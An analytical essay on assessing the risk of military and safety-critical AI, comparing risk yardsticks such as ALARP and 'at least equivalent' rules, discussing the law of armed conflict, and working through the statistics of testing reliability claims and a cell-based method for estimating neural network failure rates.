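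The government has changed its buying policy. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, so it no longer depends on any single company's conditions. The June memorandum also requires it to end contracts with companies that limit what it can do with their technology. War on the Rocks accepts that private companies should not make core policy decisions, but points out that the Pentagon will now favour suppliers with fewer limits while it can't verify what any of them deliver. If officials treat a supplier's statement of which uses its tests don't cover as a "limit", companies will have a reason to leave out information that the people writing the safety case will need.

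## What an AI system's risk should be compared with

An inspection model that misses 3 defects in 100 is too dangerous if the limit is 1 in 100, but is an improvement if the inspectors it replaces miss 5. Khlaaf and Myers West, the nuclear regulators and Hegseth disagree partly because each compares the risk of AI with something different.

### Four yardsticks

The first comparison is with a fixed risk threshold, which Khlaaf and Myers West want to apply to AI as to any other technology. Some thresholds are based on the risks people already face. The blog post *Different types of risk analysis* (2018) describes one such rule, *minimum endogenous mortality*, under which a new technical system must not add significantly to existing risks. The NRC's goal of one-thousandth of other accident risk is similar.

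The "at least equivalent" principle compares a new system with what it replaces. French law applies it to driverless road transport, according to the *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) from STRMTG, the state's technical service for cableways and guided transport. A driverless service must be at least as safe overall as the existing situation or comparable systems, for passengers, staff and everyone else on the route. Britain's Military Aviation Authority calls the principle "Globally At Least Equivalent" and says it may suit AI that replaces or assists software or human decisions.

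In the nuclear sector, an AI system has to reduce net risk under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, meaning that it removes greater risks than it adds. The operator also has to consider alternatives that nobody has installed yet. The legal test goes back to a 1949 coal industry case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the court held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible".

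Finally, an AI system's risk can be compared with the military harm of not having the system, such as ships lost because their air defences were too slow. Hegseth makes this comparison when he says that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

### One model, four answers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a naval dockyard's welds contain 1,000 defects a year. The inspectors miss 50 of them, a model would miss 30, and the requirement allows 10 to be missed. The table compares the model with the inspectors and with the requirement, and shows how the results change in two other situations.

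| Yardstick | Model replaces the inspectors | A conventional scanner that misses 10 is also available | Every dockyard runs the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | fails | fails, but the scanner passes | fails |
| At least as good as the inspectors | passes | still passes | passes on average, but may fail for defects that several yards share |
| Net reduction of risk (ALARP) | passes if nothing better is practicable and the remaining risk is tolerable | fails, unless the scanner costs grossly more than it is worth | depends on how often yards share defects |
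| Military cost of going without | passes if the navy needs the ships soon enough | passes only if the scanner would take too long | harder to pass, because one flaw could affect the whole fleet |

The inspectors also fail the fixed threshold. A dockyard that applied the threshold only to new technology would reject the model and keep a worse process, so the threshold has to apply to both the inspectors and the model.

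Whether the model is "at least equivalent" depends on what it is compared with. The Military Aviation Authority refers to existing performance targets, not what people actually achieve, and designers must first consider whether those targets are still acceptable. The dockyard's target is 10 missed defects, so on this reading the model fails even though it performs better than the inspectors.

Under ALARP, the dockyard also has to ask whether the inspectors could work alongside the model. Together they would meet the requirement if the inspectors caught 20 of the 30 defects that the model missed. If the inspectors' mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would catch 28 or 29. If both tended to miss the same faint cracks, the inspectors might catch none, so the yard should measure the overlap before it replaces any inspectors. NCC Group suggests a similar arrangement, in which the AI alerts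 an operator when it disagrees with them and the operator makes the final decision. It warns that operators could come to rely on the AI to catch their mistakes and lose their skills.

If missing more than 10 defects is intolerable, ALARP can't justify relying on the model alone, and the yard needs another safeguard, such as a pressure test that finds two-thirds of the defects the model misses.

For the military yardstick, suppose inspectors need eight weeks per submarine and the model needs one. An admiral who expects a war next month might accept the model, but in peacetime the same admiral could probably wait for the inspectors, even though the model's miss rate is the same.

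### If a conventional tool could do the job

Because the model outperforms the inspectors it replaces, a yard that compares it only with them could buy it and still pass, even if a better scanner exists. The French rule partly prevents this by requiring the comparison to take account of the state of the art and of experience with comparable systems.

The scanner would find 20 more defects a year than the model. If each missed defect causes an average of £20,000 of harm, finding those 20 would prevent £400,000 of harm a year, and under ALARP the yard would have to choose the scanner unless its extra cost was grossly above that. NCC Group expects an ALARP case for AI to be difficult wherever a conventional system can do the job adequately and reliably. However, an existing conventional system can also help the case by serving as a backup.

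The duty can also favour AI. MOD's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* notes that a new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable, and that a practice may not be good practice even if the whole industry follows it. If the model were the best reasonably practicable option, a yard that relied only on its inspectors might eventually have to justify not using it.

NCC Group also discusses tasks that neither people nor conventional software can practicably do, such as finding signs of failure in very large sets of data. AI offers the most benefit for these tasks and is hardest to check, because nobody can easily tell when it is wrong.

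### If every site misses the same defect

Suppose a supplier sends two dockyards parts with the same hidden crack. If each yard's inspectors miss it 5 times in 100, independently of each other, both yards miss it 1 time in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). If both yards instead use the same model, which misses the crack 3 times in 100 and treats the images of the two parts alike, both miss it 3 times in 100, or 12 times as often. The model still misses fewer defects in total, but a yard that finds the crack can warn the other, and with a shared model it is less likely that either yard finds it.

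The real difference is probably smaller. Inspectors who took the same course share some blind spots, and two images of similar cracks may differ enough for the model to catch one of them. A comparison at a single site cannot reveal the problem. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)*, the people accountable for military flying should understand their overall risk as well as each single risk, and overall risk is the right level for this question.

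Buying several different models is only a partial remedy. NCC Group says that developers could vary the order of the training data or train each version on a different part of it, but the effect is unpredictable and every version would need its own tests. The versions would still share any mistake in the requirements, so if the requirements left out a type of crack, none of the versions would be trained to find it.

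### The argument against a human benchmark

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a benchmark because AI fails differently from humans and less predictably. They also argue that safety concerns the harm a system causes while trying to do its task, not how skilfully it does it. Risk analysis for reactors was developed without a human benchmark because human labour could not replace a reactor.

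The argument about different failures is stronger. The inspectors might miss only hairline cracks that would take years to grow. A model that missed fewer defects could still cause an accident if a shadow on the image led it to miss a crack across half the weld. Other safeguards may also be designed for human mistakes. A supervisor may recheck work from the end of a shift, when inspectors are tired, but the model would make mistakes on unfamiliar images at any hour.

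The distinction between skill and harm is less convincing for inspection than for driving. A car can follow its route perfectly and still hit someone. In inspection, finding cracks is itself the safety function, so any crack the system misses leaves a hazard in place.

The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that refusing a better tool also causes deaths. In the dockyard example, 20 more defective welds go to sea each year if the yard rejects the model. They do not address this harm. They could answer that the yard should improve its inspections enough to meet the limit, which is right if some affordable method can do it. If none can, the yard has to choose between two processes that both fail to meet the limit.

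The reply shows that a decision-maker should compare the harm under each available option, and the present staff are only one option. It does not show that beating a human is enough, because a second inspector or more time per weld might do better than both the model and the present staff. A fixed upper limit is still useful, because without one a small improvement on a very bad practice would look acceptable.

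### What driverless cars show about such comparisons

Khlaaf and Myers West point to research on driverless cars which found that people had used misleading human benchmarks to excuse unreliable AI. Tesla's Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, shows how easily this can happen. In 2017 the American road safety regulator reported that the rate of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed the function. Quality Control Systems, a small consultancy, later obtained the data and found that for most of the cars, some of the mileage before installation was missing. The regulator had counted crashes from that period but not all the miles, so the earlier crash rate came out too high. Fewer than 6,000 of about 44,000 cars had complete records, and among those the rate had risen by 59%. Those cars may not have been typical, so the rise does not show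 that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, but the missing mileage does make the 40% figure unreliable.

Even accurate figures can also mislead if they cover different driving conditions. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on city streets, and drive equally far on each, so that they average 2.5. An automated system that works only on motorways and crashes 1.5 times per million miles looks 40% safer than the average human driver, but it crashes 50% more often than people do on motorways.

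Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has made a better comparison by measuring its cars against human drivers in the cities where it operates. Its researchers found roughly 80% fewer crashes with injuries over about 57 million miles to January 2025. The company did the analysis itself, but American operators have to report such crashes to the regulator, so outsiders can check much of it. The result is good evidence about those cars on those streets, but it is little help in judging the risk of a military lorry on a damaged road.

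Even if an AI system is safer than humans on average, people may not accept some of its mistakes. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have known not to move. Cruise had published figures suggesting that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers, but California suspended its permits within weeks, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld information about the accident.

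The French method avoids some of these problems. STRMTG says each route needs its own safety analysis, and the comparison must cover all risks to people, not only collisions. If nobody can find a comparable system, the operator may do a specific safety study instead. That provision would matter for military AI, where there is often no measured record of how well people did the job before.

### How much military need can excuse

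British military rules allow operational need to justify some risks, within limits. Under MOD guidance from 2013, a team could sometimes declare a risk ALARP and tolerable before finishing every safety measure in order to keep an essential capability, but not to save money. Commanders could also operate outside the ALARP limit for very short periods in exceptional circumstances. The overriding rule was that nobody should operate equipment unless someone had formally assessed and justified its risks.

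The Military Aviation Authority similarly holds that a risk that is tolerable for an urgent need may be intolerable for a less urgent one, and it cites the Health and Safety Executive's remark that what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war". Its rules also give more weight to deaths among the public, classifying one such death as catastrophic, the same category as the deaths of three MOD employees taking part in the activity.

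The British rules require a named person to weigh a particular risk against a particular benefit, whereas Hegseth's strategy treats speed as the greater need for the whole department at once. That person's judgment can still be wrong, because the officers who estimate the need are often the ones who want the system, and nobody can measure the benefit in a battle that did not happen. Counting only the soldiers a weapon would protect also leaves out the civilians near its targets.

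### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict protects those civilians through three main duties. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions is the treaty that sets them out most fully. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles as binding.

- **Distinction.** Forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under the protocol, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.
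- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the commander expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if they learn that the target is not military.

None of these duties sets a permitted error rate, because they apply to each attack and depend on the circumstances. Suppose 95% of the vehicles that a model identifies as military are military. If it identifies a column of armoured vehicles in an empty desert, the commander may have plenty of other evidence that it is right. If it identifies a single van outside a block of flats, a 5% chance of killing a family may call for another hour of watching, if there is time. A single legal percentage would be too strict for the first case or too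 lax for the second.

People could also treat a fixed error rate as permission to make that many mistakes. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had checked a few hundred names from a system called Lavender, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved its wide use in Gaza. It said the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. If both figures are right, about 3,700 of them may have been wrongly marked. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants. An accuracy of 90% across a list does not show that enough was done to verify any one person on it.

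Error rates still matter legally because they affect what a commander knows. An officer who knows that a tool is wrong one time in ten, and that a ten-minute check would catch most of its mistakes, would struggle to argue that skipping the check was reasonable. If a better AI tool were available and practical to use, the duty of precaution might favour using it, much as ALARP can. But an unlawful attack would not become lawful because the tool outperformed a human analyst.

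### Does AI targeting reduce civilian harm?

An AI system could plausibly avoid some of the terrible mistakes that people make under pressure. Before the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, American analysts watched a car for hours and mistook water containers for explosives. A model doesn't get tired or frightened, and it could flag a nearby school that a hurried analyst had missed.

The published evidence does not show that AI reduces civilian casualties in practice. Khlaaf and Myers West call claims of such a reduction contradictory, and argue that armies have fielded AI systems without enough testing. Their sources on Gaza are mainly press and human rights reports, which show serious problems but do not measure what would have happened without AI. Neither Shabibi's investigation of Maven nor the figures published on Operation Epic Fury show a reduction.

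Better accuracy could also lead to more deaths if AI increases the number of strikes. Suppose human teams prepare 20 strikes a day and 10% of them harm civilians, or two a day. If AI halves that rate to 5% but lets the same teams prepare 200 strikes a day, ten will harm civilians. An official could still truthfully report that each strike had become less likely to harm civilians. Any claim that a faster campaign reduces total harm by ending the war sooner would also need evidence. A fair test would compare the harm per strike and the total harm in similar operations with and without AI. Armed forces have much of the information for such a test but have not published it.

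## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Every comparison in the invented dockyard example relied on the model missing 30 defects in 1,000, a rate that a real dockyard would have to estimate by testing. Statisticians can calculate how many tests a claim needs if the system stays the same and the tests contain the same mix of inputs as real use. Machine learning systems tend to break both conditions, but the calculation for this simple case is the place to start.

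### Tests without a failure

Suppose a safety function may fail on at most a fraction p of demands. If it failed on exactly that fraction, it would pass one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse function would be less likely still to pass them all. If engineers choose n so that this probability is 5%, then after a perfect run either the function meets the limit or something happened that had at most one chance in 20. They call this 95% confidence. For a confidence C, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

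n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. The limits in the table are the upper ends of the four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the last column shows how many tests the same claim needs if one of them fails.

| Limit p | Level | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
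| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

At 95% confidence, the number of tests needed is always close to 3 / p, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests. The top row matches the weld inspection target from ONR's trials.

A single failure raises the number of tests required by about 60%, and the team has to decide in advance how many failures it will allow. If it plans for 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 4,742, a function with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 demands has two chances to pass, and will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. In practice, a team that finds a fault in a shutdown function will normally correct it. The corrected function is a different one, so testing has to start again from zero.

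Systems that meet the requirement can also easily fail the test. A function twice as reliable as the SIL 3 limit has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure, and one ten times as reliable has a 74% chance. A supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a system far more reliable than required.

A test at 95% confidence gives a function that exceeds its failure limit at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a function which has passed meets its limit can be lower than 95%. Suppose a ministry tests 100 functions, of which 90 fail slightly more often than the SIL 3 limit allows and 10 never fail. About four or five of the 90 will pass by luck, along with all 10 that never fail, so nearly a third of the functions that pass will exceed the limit. Calculating the probability that a particular function meets the limit therefore requires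 knowing or assuming something about it before testing.

For a function in constant use, the equivalent formula gives the test time in hours: T = −ln(1 − C) / λ, where λ is the permitted number of failures per hour. The lowest level, SIL 1, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours to show at 95% confidence. A hundred drones flying day and night would take four months to accumulate those hours.

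### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight is one per billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that the reliability people demand of critical software is often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. It noted that makers of software for the most critical roles do not usually demonstrate its reliability at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that such requirements for some safety-critical systems had prompted them to write the 1993 paper, their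 best known.

Probability theory shows how slowly testing builds confidence in a program. Someone who starts with no real opinion about its reliability, and then watches it run for t hours without failure, should put its chance of running another s hours without failure at roughly t / (t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is about one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million.

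Redundancy could make testing practical if the redundant programs failed independently. Two separately written programs that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would then both fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and engineers could test each of them to that level with a few dozen machines. But the direct way to check independence is to run both programs and wait for them to fail together, which again takes billions of hours. Independence is also a poor assumption. In an American experiment in the 1980s, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have, apparently because the students all found the same parts of the problem hard.

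Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software is in operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at SIL 4, its highest safety integrity level, even though, according to another part of the standard, such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. This limit on testing is one reason why makers of aircraft software are judged mostly on how they developed it.

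### What earlier evidence can add

The obvious reply to Littlewood and Strigini is that assessors know something about a new safety system before testing it, such as how it was developed and how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this earlier evidence with the tests. The assessor writes down a prior distribution, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate γ. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance of the test results at that rate, which is (1 − γ)ⁿ for n tests without a failure, and rescales the distribution to add up to 1.

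The saving depends entirely on the prior. An assessor who considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely needs 2,994 tests without a failure to be 95% sure that a function meets the SIL 3 limit, which saves one test. A strong prior could save thousands of tests, but few people can justify a full probability distribution for a system they have never seen working.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard wrote, recommends it as a way to build confidence when operating data are scarce. The assessor states only a few facts about the prior, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is below a small value ε. Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

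For a run without failures, the bleakest curve is easy to find. The assessor's favourable probability θ all sits at ε, the worst rate it allows. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above the limit p, where a bad system has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After n perfect tests, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the claim is SIL 3, so p is 0.001, and the assessor has some belief that the system is ten times better than that, so ε is 0.0001.

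| Prior belief that the system is ten times better than the limit | Perfect tests needed to be 95% sure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the assessor initially gives the reliability claim an even chance of being true, the method requires more tests than the ordinary formula because it interprets the assessor's doubts as pessimistically as possible. If the assessor already believes strongly in the claim, the tests add little, and the safety argument rests on the reasons for that belief.

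One failure greatly increases the number of tests needed. A system with a failure rate close to zero would almost never fail in a test, so a failure counts most heavily against rates near zero, and the bleakest curve now moves the favourable probability there. To prevent this, the assessor has to state a lowest credible failure rate. For a driverless car, ONR suggests, this might be the rate of catastrophic hardware failure. If the lowest rate is one in a million and the prior belief is 80%, the assessor needs about 8,500 tests after one failure, compared with 1,731 after none.

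ONR finds the method consistent with its assessment principles, which let a safety case draw on precedents from comparable circumstances when reliability data are missing. The method also quantifies engineers' informal practice of developing a system to one standard and claiming a weaker one. For a relay or a conventional controller, the prior can come from decades of experience with similar products. Neural networks have no agreed good practice and no long record connecting training methods with failure rates, so a prior belief of 80% would be little more than an opinion.

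Another reply uses the probability of perfection, which is the probability that a program contains no faults and so will never fail. If an assessor is 99% sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it handles any number of future demands without failing is at least 99%. No amount of testing could support such a claim about the distant future. Perfection is plausible for a few dozen lines of code that someone has proved correct, but not for a network that detects people in photographs, because everybody involved expects it to make mistakes.

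The idea can still help when a network is paired with a simpler device. Suppose a network fails to shut down a machine on at most 1 demand in 100, as 299 tests without a failure would suggest, and a separate conventional device has at most 1 chance in 1,000 of containing any fault. The pair can fail only if the device has a fault, and at worst a faulty device fails whenever the network does. The chance that both fail on a demand is therefore at most 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, and the assessor doesn't have to assume that their failures are independent. The conventional device contributes a factor of 1,000 to that figure and the network a factor of 100.

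### What has to be true of the tests

Every formula so far treats the tests as a fair sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Engineers describe those inputs with an **operational profile**, which lists each possible input and how often it will occur. For a valve that shuts above 150 bar, the profile is a distribution of pressures. For a camera on a vehicle, it covers weather, light, roads, dirt on the lens and everything that might be in front of the camera.

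The mix of test conditions matters as much as the number of tests. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of people in clear weather and 5% in fog, and one person in ten appears in fog. It misses 0.59% overall (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%), which is within SIL 2. If only 1% of the tests were in fog, the measured rate would be about 0.15%. Testing on more images with the same mix would make the engineers more confident in an estimate that is too low.

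Engineers must also count only real demands. For a weld inspection model, these are the defective welds, because passing sound welds doesn't show that the model can find cracks. If 20 radiographs in 1,000 show a defect, engineers need about 150,000 radiographs to collect 2,995 defects. A reactor shutdown function may face only one real demand in ten years, so its tests have to come from simulation. NCC Group warns that even detailed simulations simplify, and that small differences in data can change a model in poorly understood ways. Public datasets are larger than plant datasets but contain a different mix of cases. Real plant data are the most convincing but also the scarcest, especially for faults and broken sensors, when people rely on the safety function most.

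The tests must also be independent. Three thousand photographs from 100 visits to a site, with 30 nearly identical pictures from each, are closer to 100 tests than to 3,000. A hundred tests without a failure support a limit of only about 0.03 on the probability of failure, which is SIL 1, whereas 3,000 independent tests would be about enough for a SIL 3 claim. Cameras that watch the same object over time have this problem too. ONR describes a leading tracking system, tested on video of pedestrians, that found about 76% of the people in each frame. If its misses had been spread at random, it would have found nearly everyone within a few frames. Instead, it lost 22% of the people for more than four-fifths of the time they were in view. These figures are from 2021, and newer systems do better, but the pattern shows why repeated frames of the same object can't be counted as independent tests.

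It isn't always clear what counts as a failure, either. Engineers usually score an object detector by dividing the area its box shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. ONR gives the example of a score of 0.5, which a detector can get by drawing a box 41% too wide and 41% too tall, or by drawing one of the right size but shifted by about 18% of its width and 18% of its height. The second mistake may be much worse for a vehicle deciding whether it can squeeze past a person, but a test that counts any score above 0.5 as a success treats them the same.

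Labelling 29,956 images would also take two qualified people about 1,000 hours in total if each spent a minute on every image. People tend to make mistakes on the same faint cracks that the model gets wrong. If they notice only half of the model's errors, the true failure rate is twice the one they see. To support a limit of 0.001, they would then have to show 0.0005, which takes 5,990 tests instead of 2,995.

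Some models report a confidence score with each answer. NCC Group advises operators not to rely on these scores in use, because there is little evidence of how they correspond to the chance that the answer is right.

### Retraining, drift and an enemy

If a model passes 2,995 independent, correctly labelled tests from the right profile, the result applies only to that model. A retrained version starts with no test record, so a team that retrained every month and wanted a SIL 3 claim each time would need about 36,000 fresh test cases a year.

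Passing a test is weaker evidence of reliability when a team has tested many versions. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each of which fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000, and tests each on its own set of 2,995 cases. Any one version has a 5% chance of passing with no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 64%. If the team then fields a version that passed, the result gives little support for a claim of 95% confidence. Reusing one test set is at least as risky, because developers gradually learn which changes improve the score on those cases.

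Some of the earlier evidence may carry over to an updated model. If assessors are 95% sure that the old model met its limit and 90% sure that the new one is at least as good, they can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets the limit. After five such updates, this minimum is only 45%. The true figure may be higher, but the assessors would need fresh tests to know that. The minimum would fall very quickly under the Pentagon's target of fielding commercial models within 30 days of release.

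Test evidence for a model can become invalid when operating conditions change, even if the model does not. If the share of people who appear in fog rises from 10% to 20%, the miss rate of the detector in the earlier example increases from 0.59% to 1.08%, which lowers the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1. If the engineers recorded results separately for clear weather and fog, they can calculate the new rate from those results. Otherwise, they need new tests. Inputs of a kind that never appeared in the tests, such as smoke, require new tests in either case.

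Another problem for military systems is that an enemy chooses some of the inputs. Random testing may show that a model makes mistakes on one image in 100,000, which hardly matters if images arrive by chance, but an attacker will look for those images. ONR's 2021 report describes a T-shirt whose printed pattern let its wearer evade a common object detector of the time.

If a model fails on a fraction p of ordinary demands, and a fraction a of all demands come from an attacker who succeeds with probability q, the overall failure rate is (1 − a)p + aq. With p = 0.001, a = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the overall rate is about 0.006, six times the ordinary rate, and attacks cause nearly all of the failures. If half the demands come from the attacker, the model fails about a quarter of the time. Past data cannot establish a or q, because the attacker can change both after seeing how the model behaves. A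 team can hire people to attack the model and measure how often they succeed, but this gives only a lower bound on the danger, because a more skilled attacker may succeed more often.

### Adding up failures cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed attempt to estimate a neural network's reliability from tests for defence use, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Two of them work at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the UK Ministry of Defence. They judged that older Bayesian methods need prior knowledge that is hard to get for machine learning, and that plain statistical testing would need a very large sample because images vary in so many ways. Their method tries to get more information from each labelled example by also testing the inputs around it.

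They estimate the probability that the model will misclassify the next random input, a counterpart for classifiers of the probability of failure on demand. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often an input will land in each cell, estimate how often the model is wrong there, and add up the products:

failure rate = Σ (share of inputs in the cell × error rate in the cell)

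If three cells receive 70%, 25% and 5% of inputs, and the model is wrong on 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the inputs in them respectively, the overall failure rate is 0.07% + 0.25% + 0.5%, or 0.82%. The third cell receives the fewest inputs but accounts for more than half of the failures, which a test set without that cell would miss.

The procedure has four steps.

1. **Divide the inputs.** The cells have to be so small that everything in a cell has the same right answer. The team relies on an observation about real image collections, that two pictures of different things are always some minimum distance apart. It measures that distance in the existing data and makes the cells smaller.
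2. **Estimate the traffic.** A standard statistical technique smooths the collected examples into a map of how likely each region is. Its result is an approximate operational profile.
3. **Estimate the errors.** The team draws random points in each cell and counts how often the model gives the wrong answer. If a cell contains a labelled example, that label is the right answer. If the cell is empty, the right answer is whatever the model says most often there. If it contains examples with different labels, the team assumes that the model is always wrong in it.
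4. **Combine them.** The formula gives the failure rate, and the uncertainty in the estimates gives an upper bound.

The method has to be changed for images because they would need too many cells. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each into just two would produce a number of cells about 59,000 digits long. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate how often inputs fall in each region of that smaller space. They test only the neighbourhoods of a sample of real pictures, giving more weight to those from regions where inputs are more common.

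They first tried it on artificial data consisting of points on a square, each belonging to one of two classes. They then tried it on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For the images, they compared an ordinary model with one trained on examples altered to fool it (adversarial training).

| Data | Model | Error on the ordinary test set | Estimated failure rate |
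|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | ordinary | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | ordinary | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | ordinary | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Digits | ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits | adversarially trained | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs | ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs | adversarially trained | 16.3% | 9.7% |

On the photographs, the ordinary model looks twice as good on the test set, but it makes many more mistakes when the pictures change slightly, so the other model scores better under the cell method. Checking 25,000 neighbourhoods took nearly seven seconds each, or about 47 hours in total, which is practical.

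The absolute figures are harder to accept. If the test examples follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, then the ordinary test error estimates the same quantity without cells. In the main example the test error is 1.8%, but the method gives 0.4891% with an upper bound of 0.4899%. Both can't be right unless the test set was tiny or untypical. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' robustness, but the treatment of empty cells may also explain some of it. If a model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method still takes the model's majority vote as the correct answer, so it records no errors there.

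The image figures have similar problems. The digits sample contained 70,000 neighbourhoods, the same as the number of images in the whole collection. Since 60,000 of those images were used for training, the model had probably already learned from most of the examples. For the photographs, each pixel was randomly changed by up to a tenth of the full brightness range, which is more noise than a decent camera produces in daylight.

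The very tight upper bound accounts only for noise in the estimates, not for uncertainty about the method. Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions and discuss how each might fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Different things are always some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | new data may contain closer pairs |
| The data follow the operational profile | developers usually collect balanced data, with rare cases made common |
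| Everything in a small cell has the same right answer | fails if the estimated distance is too large |
| In every cell the model does better than guessing | the model may be badly wrong in a whole region |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | natural changes, such as lighting, follow patterns |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | hard to justify, as the paper admits |
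| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from sampling the neighbourhoods | errors in the traffic map may be larger |

### From test collections to vehicles

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to machines, where the failure rate has to fit into a wider safety argument. Their main case was an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. They ran it in a simulated tank with six kinds of object, from an oil barrel to the vehicle's docking cage. They began with a hazard analysis. A vehicle that misclassifies an asset may come too close and hit it, so they traced that chain of events through a fault tree to find how reliable the classifier had to be.

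They could not complete the last step because they had no safety target. They proposed comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but found too little data on how well people do the job, and advised the industry to start collecting it. The same lack of data makes it hard to judge AI against people in many military tasks.

Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate but also reduced its average object-detection score on the test set from 0.92 to 0.85. On a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, the same training reduced the average score from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. The estimates showed that the training could make the classifier less reliable overall, so a developer who checked only its resistance to small input changes would have fielded the worse model.

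The third case was a hospital tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19. It uses 11 measurements and gives one of three answers, so the researchers could check their method against 100,000 random samples, and the two agreed. This is the best evidence that the arithmetic works, but 11 measurements are much easier to cover than the pixels in a photograph.

The two vehicle cases cover only whether the model names an object correctly. The researchers left for later work whether it finds the object in the right place, finds it in time, and keeps track of it. They also suggest updating the estimates during use, which would suit a changing profile. If the traffic map changes but the model stays the same, engineers can recalculate the total from the error rates they already have, as with the detector in fog.

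Later work has mostly clarified the problem. In 2023 Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao, one of Dong's co-authors, found that a Bayesian assessment can be extremely optimistic if it assumes that tests are independent when the assessor is not certain they are, because software may pass a long series of similar tests and still have an unacceptable failure rate. NCC Group's 2026 doubts about testing are probably right for open-ended tasks, but they are too broad to apply to a narrow classifier with modest reliability targets and plenty of labelled data.

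### Which safety levels such evidence could support

No number of tests is enough on its own to establish a SIL, because IEC 61508 also specifies how engineers should develop the system. But test counts do show which levels are unattainable. The judgements below assume that the model is fixed and that its makers can collect independent, correctly labelled demands from real operating conditions.

| Level | Perfect tests at 95% confidence | Where the evidence is realistic |
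|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | narrow inspection tasks, such as finding weld defects |
| SIL 2 | 299 | the same, where several hundred real examples exist |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | only where demands are common, cheap to label and slow to change |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | probably nowhere at present |

The figures in Dong's paper are consistent with this, although the paper claims no SIL for its classifiers. The digit classifiers fall within the SIL 3 band, on a task with ten possible answers and 70,000 tidy examples. The better photograph classifier is barely within SIL 1, and the ordinary one is outside every band.

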